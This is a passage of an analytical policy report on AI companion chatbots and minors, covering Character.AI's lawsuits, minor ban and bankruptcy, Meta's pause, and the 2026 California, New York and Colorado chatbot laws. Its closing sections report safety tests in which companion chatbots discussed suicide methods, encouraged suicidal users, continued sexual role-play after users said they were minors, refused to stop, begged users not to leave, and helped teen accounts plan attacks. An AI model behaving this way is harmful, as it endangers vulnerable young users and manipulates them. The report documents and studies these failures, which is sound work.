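In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She had to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, and also decide whether the app was a product. Under American law, a manufacturer can be held responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts have usually refused to apply that rule to ideas, such as the contents of a book. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages.

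The distinction lets families challenge a design decision without asking a jury to condemn a particular sentence. It will be hard to apply to some of the worst behaviour, though. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design, but if a character tells a boy that it cannot bear to be apart from him, the fault could lie in the design, the words or both.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not publish. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the conversations had caused Sewell's death. Other developers also cannot learn from the settlement which safeguards would have been enough.

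### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit. Minors therefore had almost four weeks' notice, whereas Replika's subscribers had received none.

Minors could keep their accounts and use the company's other features, such as making videos with characters. The main replacement for chat was Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and chooses what happens next. A 15-year-old can still follow a character through an adventure, but she can't tell the character about her parents' divorce. The format gives minors much less opportunity to become dependent on a character or confide in it, but it also removes the comfort and the practice at difficult conversations that some young people valued.

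To find minors, Character.AI used its own age-prediction model and outside tools, including Persona, an identity-checking service that OpenAI also uses. Adults misclassified as minors could prove their age with a selfie or, if necessary, an identity document. The company does not appear to have published error rates. It had said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, but if that figure was based on stated ages, it would leave out minors who had entered false birth dates.

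### Whether minors stayed, got around the checks or moved

The evidence on what minors did next is poor. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. It cites the many young people on TikTok who share funny conversations and characters they have made. These posts are weak evidence of evasion, because some may come from adults or show chats from before the ban. In October 2026, forty attorneys general reached a conclusion similar to the study's, calling the restrictions incomplete and open to circumvention.

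Some minors probably moved to other apps, since hundreds of companions are available and few have comparable checks. British visitors to pornography sites switched sites in the same way after age checks began. But nobody appears to have published figures that follow former Character.AI users. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents about AI companions, gives some idea of which apps they might choose. Among the teenagers' posts that named a platform, 62% named Character.AI and under 3% named Janitor AI, a rival. These totals combine posts from before and after the ban, so they cannot show whether users moved.

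The same study suggests that parents would often fail to notice a move. Parents mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did, but companion platforms only about half as often. The only companion app they named more often than teenagers did was PolyBuzz, which appeared in 11% of parents' posts that named a platform. That is only about seven posts, too few to support any conclusion about PolyBuzz.

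### What teenagers wrote about restrictions

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) gives the fullest account of how young users see these restrictions. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched them for terms connected with attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to identify which of the remaining posts were probably by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of teachers and parents. They also used a language model to extract quotations and kept only those that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by subject, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics.

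Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it classed a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. The search terms also favoured people with problems. The study can show what kinds of experience teenagers report, but not how common each one is.

Some of the writers supported protection but objected to losing access altogether. One thought platforms should set sensible limits for younger users and prevent sexual material. Another said many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through difficult moments, and not mainly for sex. A third had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that abrupt, total restrictions can harm supportive uses, and that users wanted alternatives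 and time to adjust.

That conclusion relies on users' own judgement of what helped them, and a teenager who is dependent on a companion might describe it in the same terms. One user in the study had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable, and another built a replacement with an AI coding tool because they couldn't bear to wait for access. These reactions are a reason to end access gradually, but they also suggest that some users needed to be less reliant on the app.

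Telling a chatbot their age did not reliably protect users either. One user wrote that a character began flirting during role-play and continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact after the user said they were underage. Another had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. When a user told one chatbot to stop, it replied that it would continue. The study does not date these incidents, so some may have happened before Character.AI ended open-ended chat. They still matter for any companion that admits minors, because the software continued despite having the information it needed to stop.

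At least one user stopped using a platform after it restricted their account and asked for a face scan to check their age. The user feared being hacked or identified. A company might count this as successfully excluding a minor, although nobody had established the user's age.

### Meta's pause of AI characters

Meta announced in January 2026 that it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and those Meta suspected were under 18 based on its age-prediction model. Meta said it would restore access once it had built a new version with parental controls. The pause went further than Meta's October 2025 promise to let parents switch off private chats with characters.

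Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Meta said it had age-appropriate protections, but a lonely 15-year-old can also confide in an assistant. Because Meta removed only a set of personalities, its restriction takes less away from teenagers than Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat, and probably protects them less from dependence.

Meta's August settlement with the states left the pause voluntary. Outside New Mexico, where a court ordered safeguards on chatbots, Meta can therefore decide when the characters return and how they talk to a 13-year-old.

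### What moved each company

In Replika's case, the regulator mattered most. Luka blocked Italian users because of the Garante's order, and it introduced new age checks while asking the Garante to lift that order. Publicity mattered indirectly, because press reports prompted the Garante to investigate. How long the improvements lasted also seems to have depended on the regulator's attention, since Luka left obvious gaps in its age checks after the service was allowed to reopen.

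Lawsuits and legislators both put pressure on Character.AI. The company announced new safety measures when Garcia sued in October 2024, and a separate model for minors in December, days after two Texas families sued. Minors could still use the app after those changes. The decision to end their chats came after more families had sued and the FTC had begun its inquiry into companion chatbots, and one day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not credit the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to. The sequence suggests that individual suits led to better safeguards, but the company ended minors' chats only when a ban had become a realistic prospect.

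Publicity probably mattered more for Meta. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules on romantic chats with children, and senators and state attorneys general demanded explanations. But Meta announced the pause only in January, days before its trial in New Mexico was due to begin. Pausing was easier for Meta than for Character.AI, because Meta's income comes from advertising on social networks and not from its characters.

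### State lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

The families' settlement did not bind the states, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the same week the settlement became public. The state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. The complaint mentions chatbots modelled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and others that called themselves psychologists or doctors. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. In the court papers it reviewed for *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations.

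Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that it could no longer fund its business in its present form because of high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The company named these causes together, so the filing does not show how much the lawsuits contributed, or whether excluding minors did. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing consumer protection law, but they cannot collect a penalty ahead of other creditors, so Kentucky could win its case and receive little.

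Two days after the filing, the 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. They pointed out that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A consent decree might have prevented a reversal by binding the company's successors, but no state had obtained one.

The states also object to Character.AI's proposed sale of users' conversations. The company stores every exchange on its servers, and excluding minors from chat in 2025 did not remove what they had already written. In November, TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reported that the coalition had grown to 42. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the sale would include explicit conversations with children.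 Under the June 2026 ruling against Meta, a buyer that knew a user was under 13 would need a parent's consent to use her chats, but a 14-year-old's messages have no such protection.

The company hopes a buyer will keep Character.AI running. If it does not find one, it will close the platform (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The adults among the app's more than 20 million monthly users could then lose their companions too.

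## The California and New York chatbot laws of 2026

Character.AI limited minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer of the company could reverse the change, but state laws would bind the buyer too. California has had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more demanding one, Adam's Law, on 10 September, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed another on 28 October. Both newer laws set detailed rules for what a chatbot may say to a minor.

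### SB 243, California's first chatbot law

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so a general assistant can qualify. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

Some of the California law's duties protect users of every age. A company must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled. It may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The company must also publish the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

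If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

These extra duties would have done little for Nora, the 12-year-old who gave a false birth year. They apply only when the company knows a user's age, a weakness COPPA shares. Her conversations were also too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. The sexual content rule covers sexually explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a company could argue that it does not cover a written love scene between Nora and her companion.

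The suicide protocol can reduce users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to monitor and analyse conversations to detect suicidal thoughts, and may end up keeping sensitive information about users' mental health.

### Adam Raine and the second law

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2026 eight states also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot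 behavior with kids* (2026).

California's second law is officially called "Adam's Law", almost certainly after Adam Raine, though its text does not identify him. His death also influenced the debate in New York, where his mother, Maria, campaigned for a similar bill (Hoodline, 2026). Alex Bores, one of that bill's sponsors, cited Adam's death as the kind it should prevent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

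Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations with them. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply.

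Adam's Law instead tells companies what precautions to take. Earlier versions, which CalMatters (2026) summarises, included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors and let families seek punitive damages, but legislators removed both provisions before passing the law. The state Senate approved the final version 39–0.

### Determining ages or protecting everyone

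Under Adam's Law, a company can no longer avoid its duties to minors by not asking users' ages. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives it two options: determine each user's age, or give every user the protections meant for minors. (The law uses "child" for anyone under 18.)

A company that chooses the first option will rely mainly on an age signal. A separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires the makers of phone and computer operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an app's developer must request the signal when a user downloads and opens the app. The signal places the user in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age band.

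The signal reveals little and needs no face scan or passport. It would help Nora if a parent had set up her phone with her real birth date, because the app would learn that she was under 13 even if she typed a different age into its own form. The company would then find it hard to deny actual knowledge under COPPA as well. But the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered during setup. If Nora set up the phone herself or used her older brother's, the app could receive a signal for an adult.

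Some users have no age signal, particularly those who open a chatbot in a web browser. For them, a company must meet the standard in California's social media law, which requires the company to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor. The state attorney general proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and was due to complete them by the end of the year. The proposal accepts face estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. A minor may therefore face a stricter check on a website than in an app.

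The second option, protecting everyone, avoids these checks but would be unpopular with adults. Every user would start with a two-hour daily limit and no memory of earlier conversations, and the company could not change those settings until it had actual knowledge that the user was an adult. A companion app that sells a lasting relationship could hardly operate that way. The option suits tools that people use briefly and that don't have to remember them.

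### Duties towards minors who use the chatbot

A company that admits minors must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the company's tests for four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. If the company relies only on publicly available tests, it must explain why it ran no others. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

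This improves on the British assessment Snap wrote for My AI, because a Californian company will have to report what its tests found as well as what it expects. The list of harms is also narrower than the category of "potentially harmful" content that troubled the Ninth Circuit in California's design code, though a court could still object to parts of it.

Four default settings address how long and how often a minor uses the chatbot:

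- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the company's companion chatbots is limited to two hours a day.

These settings stay in place unless a parent changes them through an account linked to the minor's. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to a stored conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile, and the company can turn memory on by default if effective safeguards keep it from making the chatbot less safe.

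The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent. The chatbot must not encourage self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, discourage a minor from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern, or help her hide her use of the app. It must not express romantic interest in her, claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, claim a special understanding of her, or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. It also must not discourage breaks, tell her she needs to come back often, ask for purchases to keep the relationship going, or give "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

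Together these rules cover nearly everything that went wrong in Nora's chats. The character could not flirt with her, promise to keep her suicidal thoughts secret, or tell her it felt lonely when she said goodnight. The company could still store the name of her school and the medicine she takes, but it could use that information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service she requested and keeping users safe. It could not sell the information or use it to target advertising at her.

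When a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company believes there is a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a linked parent or give the minor a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so could put the minor in serious danger. This exception matters for a teenager whose distress comes from abuse at home, and the company can still help her reach a crisis line.

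If a company learns that a minor has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families in earlier lawsuits had to obtain chat logs to find out what had happened, and a company that deleted the logs would have destroyed the best evidence.

### Audits, penalties and a six-month gap

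Adam's Law requires independent audits every two years, with the first due by 1 January 2029 for products already on the market. The auditor must describe the company's precautions and the tests it ran to see whether they worked. The public gets only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a longer summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, but both have these terms.

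Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This probably includes most specialist companion apps, among them some with the fewest safeguards. An audit can be expensive for a small developer, but a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager does not depend on its maker's revenue. The smaller companies must still carry out risk assessments and follow the rules on conduct.

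Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If one negligent violation affected 10,000 minors, the maximum would be $50 million. Families can also sue, but only over the protections inside the product and only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A family whose 14-year-old received a few flirtatious messages and was not upset by them would have no claim.

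Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's three extra duties towards known minors, but the rules that replace them do not begin until 1 July. During those six months, a company must determine its users' ages or prepare to protect everyone, yet California's chatbot laws will not require it to give minors break reminders or keep sexual images from them. The suicide protocol for all users remains, and other laws on sexual material still apply. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and companies have little reason to remove safeguards they would have to replace by July.

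### The incentive to exclude minors

A company that excludes minors avoids most of these duties, including assessing risks to minors, offering parental controls, limiting session times and paying for audits. It still has to determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so, and it faces penalties if it fails.

For a small companion app, excluding minors is the obvious choice, because receiving an age signal from Apple or Google costs little, while building a separate version for minors takes staff, testing and legal advice. A new owner of Character.AI would have the same reason to keep minors out of open-ended chat. A teenager who got past the age check with a borrowed phone would get none of the protections meant for minors, because the law imposes those only on companies that admit them.

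Large companies have more reason to keep their teenage users, because many students already use ChatGPT or Gemini for homework and the companies can afford the compliance work. The law may therefore move teenagers from specialist companions to general assistants. That could be good if the assistants comply with the rules, though Adam Raine's parents blame a general assistant for his death.

Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill because it might have banned minors from companion chatbots. Adam's Law lets each company decide whether to ban minors, but a ban is the cheapest way to comply.

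### New York's twelve banned features

New York's law is much shorter and concentrates on the chatbot's behaviour. It applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, whether or not the system can sustain a relationship. A tool for customer service, research or technical help is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors:

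| Subject | Banned features |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature |
| Relationships | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority; other features simulating companionship that the attorney general identifies |
| Emotional style | Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's feelings |
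| Memory | Using health or personal information from more than 12 hours earlier or from any previous session |
| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit content |
| Engagement | Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails |

The first draft of New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me", which would have made ordinary sentences awkward. The final law drops that rule and bans all flattery, whereas the draft restricted only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

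They also removed the right of injured users to sue. Under the draft, if a user harmed herself after a chatbot encouraged it, a court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. That would have helped families with the hardest part of their cases, proving what caused a death. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that such lawsuits would expose companies to unquantifiable risk and discourage useful products.

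Under the final law, only the attorney general can sue. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The FTC imposed a similar remedy on Kurbo, the weight-loss app. The law does not specify whether each reply, each user or each feature counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for a popular chatbot is unclear.

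Parents in New York cannot switch any of these features back on. In California, a mother who thinks her 15-year-old benefits from a companion with a memory can allow it.

The memory rule could also weaken protection against suicide. At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health", but the law restricts using that information, not storing it. Suppose Nora writes on Monday that she would rather not wake up, and on Tuesday that she is tired of everything. Monday's message makes Tuesday's much more alarming, but a literal reading of the law would stop the chatbot from taking it into account. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its memory restriction. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law and should address this problem early.

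### Age checks in New York

New York allows a company to offer the twelve features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The company cannot rely on not knowing a user's age, so it must either check adults' ages too or give them a chatbot without flattery, opinions or personal memories.

The approved methods are those that New York allows for social media under the SAFE for Kids Act, whose rules include limits on errors. The chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but those rules do not begin until 25 January, and NetChoice has asked a court to block the Act. The chatbot law therefore requires a company to use another reasonable method if the social media rules are not in effect, one that guards against evasion and keeps little information. The company can accept a user's word that she is a minor but not that she is an adult.

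California's age signal might fail that test, because it passes on an age that someone typed during setup. A company that operates in both states may need a face scan or another check for New Yorkers even when it can rely on the signal for Californians.

Under the fallback, companies must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. They may use the information they collect only to check age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires them to keep it. Immediate deletion should reduce the damage from breaches like the one at Discord's contractor. It could also make mistakes harder to correct, since an adult who appeals may have to show her face or submit a document again.

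### One friendly reply under both laws

Suppose Nora uses a companion chatbot on a phone set up with her real age. On Monday she tells it she is dreading a maths test, and on Wednesday she says she got a B. The chatbot replies, "I'm so proud of you! You were really nervous on Monday, but you're so smart. I'm always here if you need me." Many parents would be happy if a teacher or an aunt sent that message.

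| Part of the reply | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so proud of you!" | Doubtful, because it may claim an emotion | Probably banned, because it suggests human emotion |
| "You were really nervous on Monday" | Not allowed unless a parent has turned on memory | Banned, even if a parent approves |
| "you're so smart" | Probably allowed, because the praise is modest | Banned if it counts as flattery |
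| "I'm always here if you need me" | Doubtful, because it may encourage emotional reliance | Probably banned, because it implies a personal relationship |

California requires a company to take reasonable measures to prevent the listed behaviour, so one warm sentence does not prove a violation. New York's law bans a feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, even if the company tried to prevent it. Because language models vary their replies, a company cannot guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter a user, and a cautious company may decide not to serve minors in New York. The Business Council of New York State warned that an earlier version of the bill would deprive minors of educational opportunities and technological literacy.

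The laws' wording is also uncertain. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, calls the California and New York laws the most comprehensive so far. But she said New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Courts have already blocked parts of California's design code as too vague, and a rule against flattery or opinions also singles out speech by its content.

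A safer reply would be, "A B means you got most of it right. Do you want to go over the questions you missed?" This is polite and useful, and it should satisfy both laws. It sounds like a tutor, which is roughly what the two legislatures wanted. Nora would get less warmth from it, and so would have less reason to come back every night for six weeks.

### Colorado and the other states

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse. Colorado's governor signed one of the broader ones on 29 May, and its requirements begin on 1 January 2027. The law covers publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), so it too reaches beyond products sold as companions.

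Companies in Colorado must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or rewards for using the chatbot more. It must also take technically feasible measures to prevent sexually explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Companies must give minors and their parents tools to manage privacy and account settings. "Simulated emotional dependence" would cover Nora's lonely goodnight message, but probably not praise for a test result.

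Companies must tell users of every age that they are talking to AI and must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) adds that companies must submit annual reports from July 2027, which the state will publish. The attorney general can require extra figures on how well the safeguards work. He published draft rules in August and took comments until late October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the final rules require companies to report failure rates, parents in Colorado could learn more about a chatbot than Californians will from a summary of a confidential audit.

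The state laws overlap enough that a company can meet some duties in several states at once. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age estimation techniques to satisfy the California and Colorado laws. Colorado has also passed its own law on age signals from operating systems, with penalties of up to $7,500 for each minor affected by an intentional violation. Differences on memory and parental choice will be harder to reconcile. A company could apply New York's rules everywhere, build a version for each state, or exclude minors nationwide.

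### The bills in Congress

A federal law could replace these state rules with one standard, but none of the main bills appears to have passed both chambers by early December 2026. They take three different approaches to minors:

- The GUARD Act, which two senators introduced the day before Character.AI announced its restrictions, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.
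- The CHAT Act would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, after a check of every user's age.
- The KIDS Act is a wider package of children's online safety measures from the House of Representatives, and it includes rules on chatbots.

The House passed a bipartisan package by a large majority on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package appears to have been a compromise version of the KIDS Act. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen (2026),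 in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff had introduced another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control.

Whether a federal law overrides stricter state laws may matter more than the rules it sets. House Republicans' drafts of children's online safety bills in late 2025 contained clauses that would have overridden such laws. A final law with a broad clause of this kind could cancel New York's twelve bans and replace them with milder rules. A law that set only a minimum standard would leave the bans in place.

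President Donald Trump has pressed states not to regulate AI. His executive order of December 2025 called for a national law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. The order gives companies an argument against the broader parts of these statutes, such as New York's checks on adults, but it cannot repeal a state law.

### The argument over banning minors

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University who wrote *Unwired* (2023), a book about addictive technology, favours setting strict limits early. She argues that lawmakers waited for proof of harm from social media, and by the time they acted, companies had built profitable businesses on young people's attention and had the money to resist. Teenagers had also arranged their social lives around the apps by then, which made it hard for any one of them to leave.

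Meta's history supports the point about delay. Instagram launched in 2010, the states sued in 2023, and Meta has until early 2027 to make the changes it agreed to. Replika's history suggests another reason to act early, because users who are already attached to a companion can suffer when the company ends the relationship. Preventing a 12-year-old from starting such a relationship avoids that harm.

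Lawmakers who accept this argument would be acting before the evidence is complete, and a ban would stop uses that minors describe as helpful. Supporters can answer that lifting a temporary ban is easier than removing an established product. But a ban would make it harder to learn how minors fare with safer versions, since few companies would build them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, opposes bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that each new technology provokes a rush to protect children, and that lawmakers are copying age verification, content restrictions and bans that did not work for social media. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without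 protecting children. She prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Ambrose is right that a ban can fail, as the minimum ages for Facebook and Australian social media did for many children. But calling age checks "ineffective" is too sweeping, given the drop in visits to pornography sites in Britain. The parental controls she prefers do little for a minor whose parents never link an account, which is why California makes the strict settings the default.

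The two sides disagree partly about where the danger comes from. If it comes from particular behaviour, such as flirting, secrecy and pleas to stay, lawmakers can forbid that behaviour and still let minors use companions. If a simulated friendship harms a 12-year-old even when every message is kind, only a ban or something close to New York's law would address it. Existing studies cannot settle this, because they mostly compare minors who use companions with minors who don't, and rarely compare one kind of companion with another.

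Both sides may also give too little weight to age. The case for a ban is stronger for a 9-year-old than for a 17-year-old who will soon have unrestricted access. California makes some distinctions by age, letting parents block access for children under 16 and loosening the memory rule at 16, while New York applies all twelve bans until a user turns 18.

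## Tests of safeguards inside the conversation

The new state laws depend on companies being able to make a chatbot refer suicidal minors to a crisis line, refuse to flirt with minors, and let them leave without pressing them to stay. Researchers test this by posing as a troubled user, or by having one language model pose as the user while another grades the replies. In these tests, general assistants mostly refuse sexual role-play with minors but often miss signs of suicidal thinking. Companion apps respond considerably worse than general assistants to users in crisis.

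### The same suicidal crisis on eight chatbots

The most direct comparison comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. The team ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations. In each, a language model played one of six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, at one of two stages, either having suicidal thoughts without a plan or planning a suicide. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of person, stage and chatbot, using the chatbot versions publicly available between May and July 2026.

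GPT-5.4 graded every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as giving information about methods or discouraging professional care, and seven protective ones. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful instances:

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
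| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps responded worse when the user was in more danger. Replika averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the user had a plan. The average for the "best friend" rose from 10.6 to 21.2. At the planning stage, these apps more often glorified suicide, encouraged the next step or discussed methods. But the share of GPT-5.5 conversations above the threshold fell at that stage, from 23.3% to 10%.

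A chatbot can detect the danger and still reply unsafely. Grok detected the risk in 85% of its conversations, but nearly as many contained five or more harmful instances. A law that required companies only to detect suicidal thoughts would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but a single model from the same company as GPT-5.5 applied them. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking, since a competitor's model did best. The rise at the planning stage is less certain, because more explicit messages may have made harm easier for the grader to detect. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chat, so its results for the teenage personas are best read as showing what a minor would encounter after getting past the age check.

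### Manipulative design in five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues studied the whole app, not only the conversation. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script while using Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky, and pairs of colleagues then labelled the recordings. They found more than 270 instances of manipulative design, many meant to sell subscriptions. Linky gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications, then sent dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning these notifications off involved at least four settings on two screens.

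The researcher also told each companion about a plan to cancel and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" Replika's asked why, while HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty and then walked away. These single replies show that such pleas occur in ordinary use, but not how often.

All five companies' terms of service implied that users were responsible for what the chatbot wrote and for their own safety. The evaluation, published in May 2026, did not test age checks. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes an earlier assessment by Common Sense Media that did test them and found that teenagers could easily get around them.

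### Assistants tested on teenagers' accounts

Campaign groups have run most of the tests in which adults pose as minors on general assistants. In November 2025 Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all missed clear signs of mental distress in tests that used teen accounts where available. The assistants performed much worse in longer conversations, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Meta objected that the test predated important safety updates (Education Week, 2025).

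In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika. They registered accounts for 13-year-olds and collected 720 responses about violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* reports that only Claude consistently refused, and that here too the chatbots often became more dangerous as the conversation went on.

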